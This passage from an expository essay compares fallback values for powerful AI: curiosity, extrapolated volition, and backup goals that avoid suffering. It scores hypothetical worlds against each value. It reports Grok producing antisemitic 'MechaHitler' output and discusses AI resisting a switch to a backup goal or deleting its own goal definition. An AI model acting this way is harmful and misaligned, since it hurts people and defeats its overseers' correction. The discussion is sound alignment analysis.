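The empty solar system is especially awkward because this value was meant to rule out Empty. These cases are speculative, and some are jokes, but they show that the outcome depends heavily on exactly how the value is defined. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* concludes that making an AI maximally curious is about as hard as giving it good values, so the plan does not avoid the original problem.

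Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, whereas an AI with curiosity as its ultimate goal would have no reason to stop. He accepts that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it was not the only one.

Two years later, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both prominent critics of the AI companies, returned to the plan in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By then they discussed it mainly as a plan for "truth-seeking" AI. They recount that xAI instructed its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could support well, and that Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said afterwards that Grok had been too eager to please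 and too easy to manipulate. He complained that the problem was in the underlying model as well as its instructions, and proposed training new versions on data without the material he blamed.

This episode shows that xAI did not get the behaviour it asked for, but it does not test Musk's prediction about what a truly curious and powerful AI would do with us. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that valued truth above everything would be lethal, because keeping humans happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths.

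### Leaving the decision open

A preference for interesting futures settles cases that the main theory leaves open, but another fallback is to wait. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so someone who knew this would not help Fred by handing him box A.

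The method will often produce no clear answer when applied to all of humanity. People's better-informed wishes might be impossible to predict, which Yudkowsky calls "spread", or be contradictory, which he calls "muddle". His example of muddle is someone who would want a banana only as long as he did not have one. Where the course of humanity is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the uncertainty becomes too great, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely".

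Yudkowsky also makes it easier to block a future than to bring one about. He thinks that if our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we cannot understand, we would have a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. People need less agreement to block a narrow range of futures than a wide one. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might also counter a weak, muddled wish held by 60 per cent.

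These rules don't consistently favour either side. A policy of keeping options open excludes ending all sentient life, because that would remove every later chance to decide. A small minority might also be able to block a future with torture in it. But a strict negative utilitarian who wanted to avoid every future with any suffering would need to exclude nearly all futures, which requires far more agreement.

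Waiting also has a downside for a negative utilitarian, because suffering continues in the meantime. If a world produces 10 units of suffering a year and the decision takes 50 years, 500 units accumulate during the delay, more than all the suffering in Mixed. Keeping options open is a policy for people who still have a choice. It aims only to ensure that someone is still around to decide whether Near-paradise is better than Empty. It doesn't settle that question, because it doesn't rank complete histories such as the six worlds.

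### Backup goals that avoid suffering

Extrapolated volition might never work. In a December 2014 paper, Bostrom notes that it may be very difficult to implement and looks for less ideal values that would be easier to give an AI.

Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, suggests that people who give priority to suffering concentrate on avoiding the worst outcomes. Reaching a utopia requires the right people to build the AI, choose good values, describe them correctly and work out how to instil them. Gloor thinks it may be much easier to avoid terrible futures than to reach one particular good one. One of his proposals is a backup goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety criteria. The backup goal would be simpler and less ambitious, and therefore less likely to have very bad results.

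Caspar Oesterheld worked out a similar idea, which *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* summarises. If U₁ is the AI's main goal and U₂ the backup, the AI pursues:

U₁ if U₁ passes the test, and U₂ if it fails.

Writing both goals into one conditional rule might keep the AI from resisting a switch to the backup goal, because the switch is then part of the AI's goal. The backup should be cautious. For instance, it might make the AI risk-averse, so that it prefers compromise with other agents to conflict. Such a goal can be safer while achieving less of what its designers care about.

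Gloor admits that people with different values would have to agree on the safety criteria, and that the backup has to take over in the right circumstances. A preference for interesting futures has the same problem when it replaces a moral theory, because someone must decide what counts as failure.

Curiosity looks like a poor fallback on Gloor's account. He lists several ways an AI with no interest in suffering might still cause it. One is simulating the evolution of life in great detail to gather information, which could create vast numbers of sentient animals. Most AIs would do this only as a means to some other end, and an AI that wanted only to make paperclips might devote few resources to it, because the same resources could make more paperclips. A curious AI would have less reason to limit these simulations, because gathering information is its goal.

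Requiring sentient beings excludes Mindless but increases the risk of something like Miserable. Gloor worries about "near misses", where designers try to specify happy beings but make a mistake, and the AI fills the universe with miserable ones. An AI with no goals concerning sentient beings is less likely to make this error.

Yudkowsky argues in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) that AI designs should be far removed from any design that could produce a fate worse than death, meaning an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly and paperclips filling the universe. If an AI contains an exact description of everything we value, a single error that reverses the sign could make it pursue the opposite. Of the six worlds, Miserable ranks first if the sign is reversed in either total utilitarianism or strict negative utilitarianism. Reversing the interest scores puts Empty first, so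 interest is the safer goal in this respect.

This is in tension with backup goals that avoid suffering, because an AI has to represent suffering to avoid it. Yudkowsky considers defining a harmless decoy, such as a meaningless code on a piece of paper, as the worst possible thing. If the sign of the AI's goals were reversed, it would then cover the universe in pieces of paper. He rejects this because an intelligent AI would see that only its own definition made the paper likely to appear, and would delete the definition. He prefers early systems that avoid all large effects except those their operators approve, and that never learn to tell death from anything worse.

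*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* argues that if an AI's other goals have no upper limit, only an infinitely strong rule against causing suffering will work reliably. If they are limited, a finite penalty is enough. Suppose interest can never exceed 100 and each unit of suffering, such as a headache, subtracts 101. Then no amount of interest can outweigh one certain headache, but a one-in-a-million chance of a headache lowers the expected score by only about 0.0001. Untroubled could still rank above Empty despite such a risk, which strict priority for avoiding suffering does not allow. Near-paradise would remain below Empty, at 70 − 101 = −31.

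| Fallback | Ranks an inhabited world above Empty? | Avoids great suffering? | Requires sentient beings? | Avoids worthless extremes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI's curiosity | Not reliably | No | No | No |
| Interest that inhabitants feel | Yes | No | Yes | Not if they can be deceived or rewired |
| Waiting for wishes to agree | It gives no ranking, but keeps people in existence | Only if enough people object | Yes, while people decide | Only if enough people object |
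| A backup goal that avoids suffering | No | Yes, if it works | No | No |

A goal that only avoids suffering gives an AI no reason to prefer Near-paradise to an empty world. Gloor and Oesterheld can accept this, since their backups apply only after the main goal has failed, when the alternative may be far worse than emptiness. Suppose designers must choose in advance between an ambitious backup, which has a 99 per cent chance of leading to Near-paradise and a 1 per cent chance of leading to Miserable, and a cautious one, which always leads to Mindless. The ambitious backup has an expected suffering of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 900 = 9.99 units and the cautious one has none, so the strict view favours the cautious one. Total utilitarianism favours the ambitious one, with an expected score of about 9,891 against 0, and would do so even if the chance of Miserable were 92 per cent.
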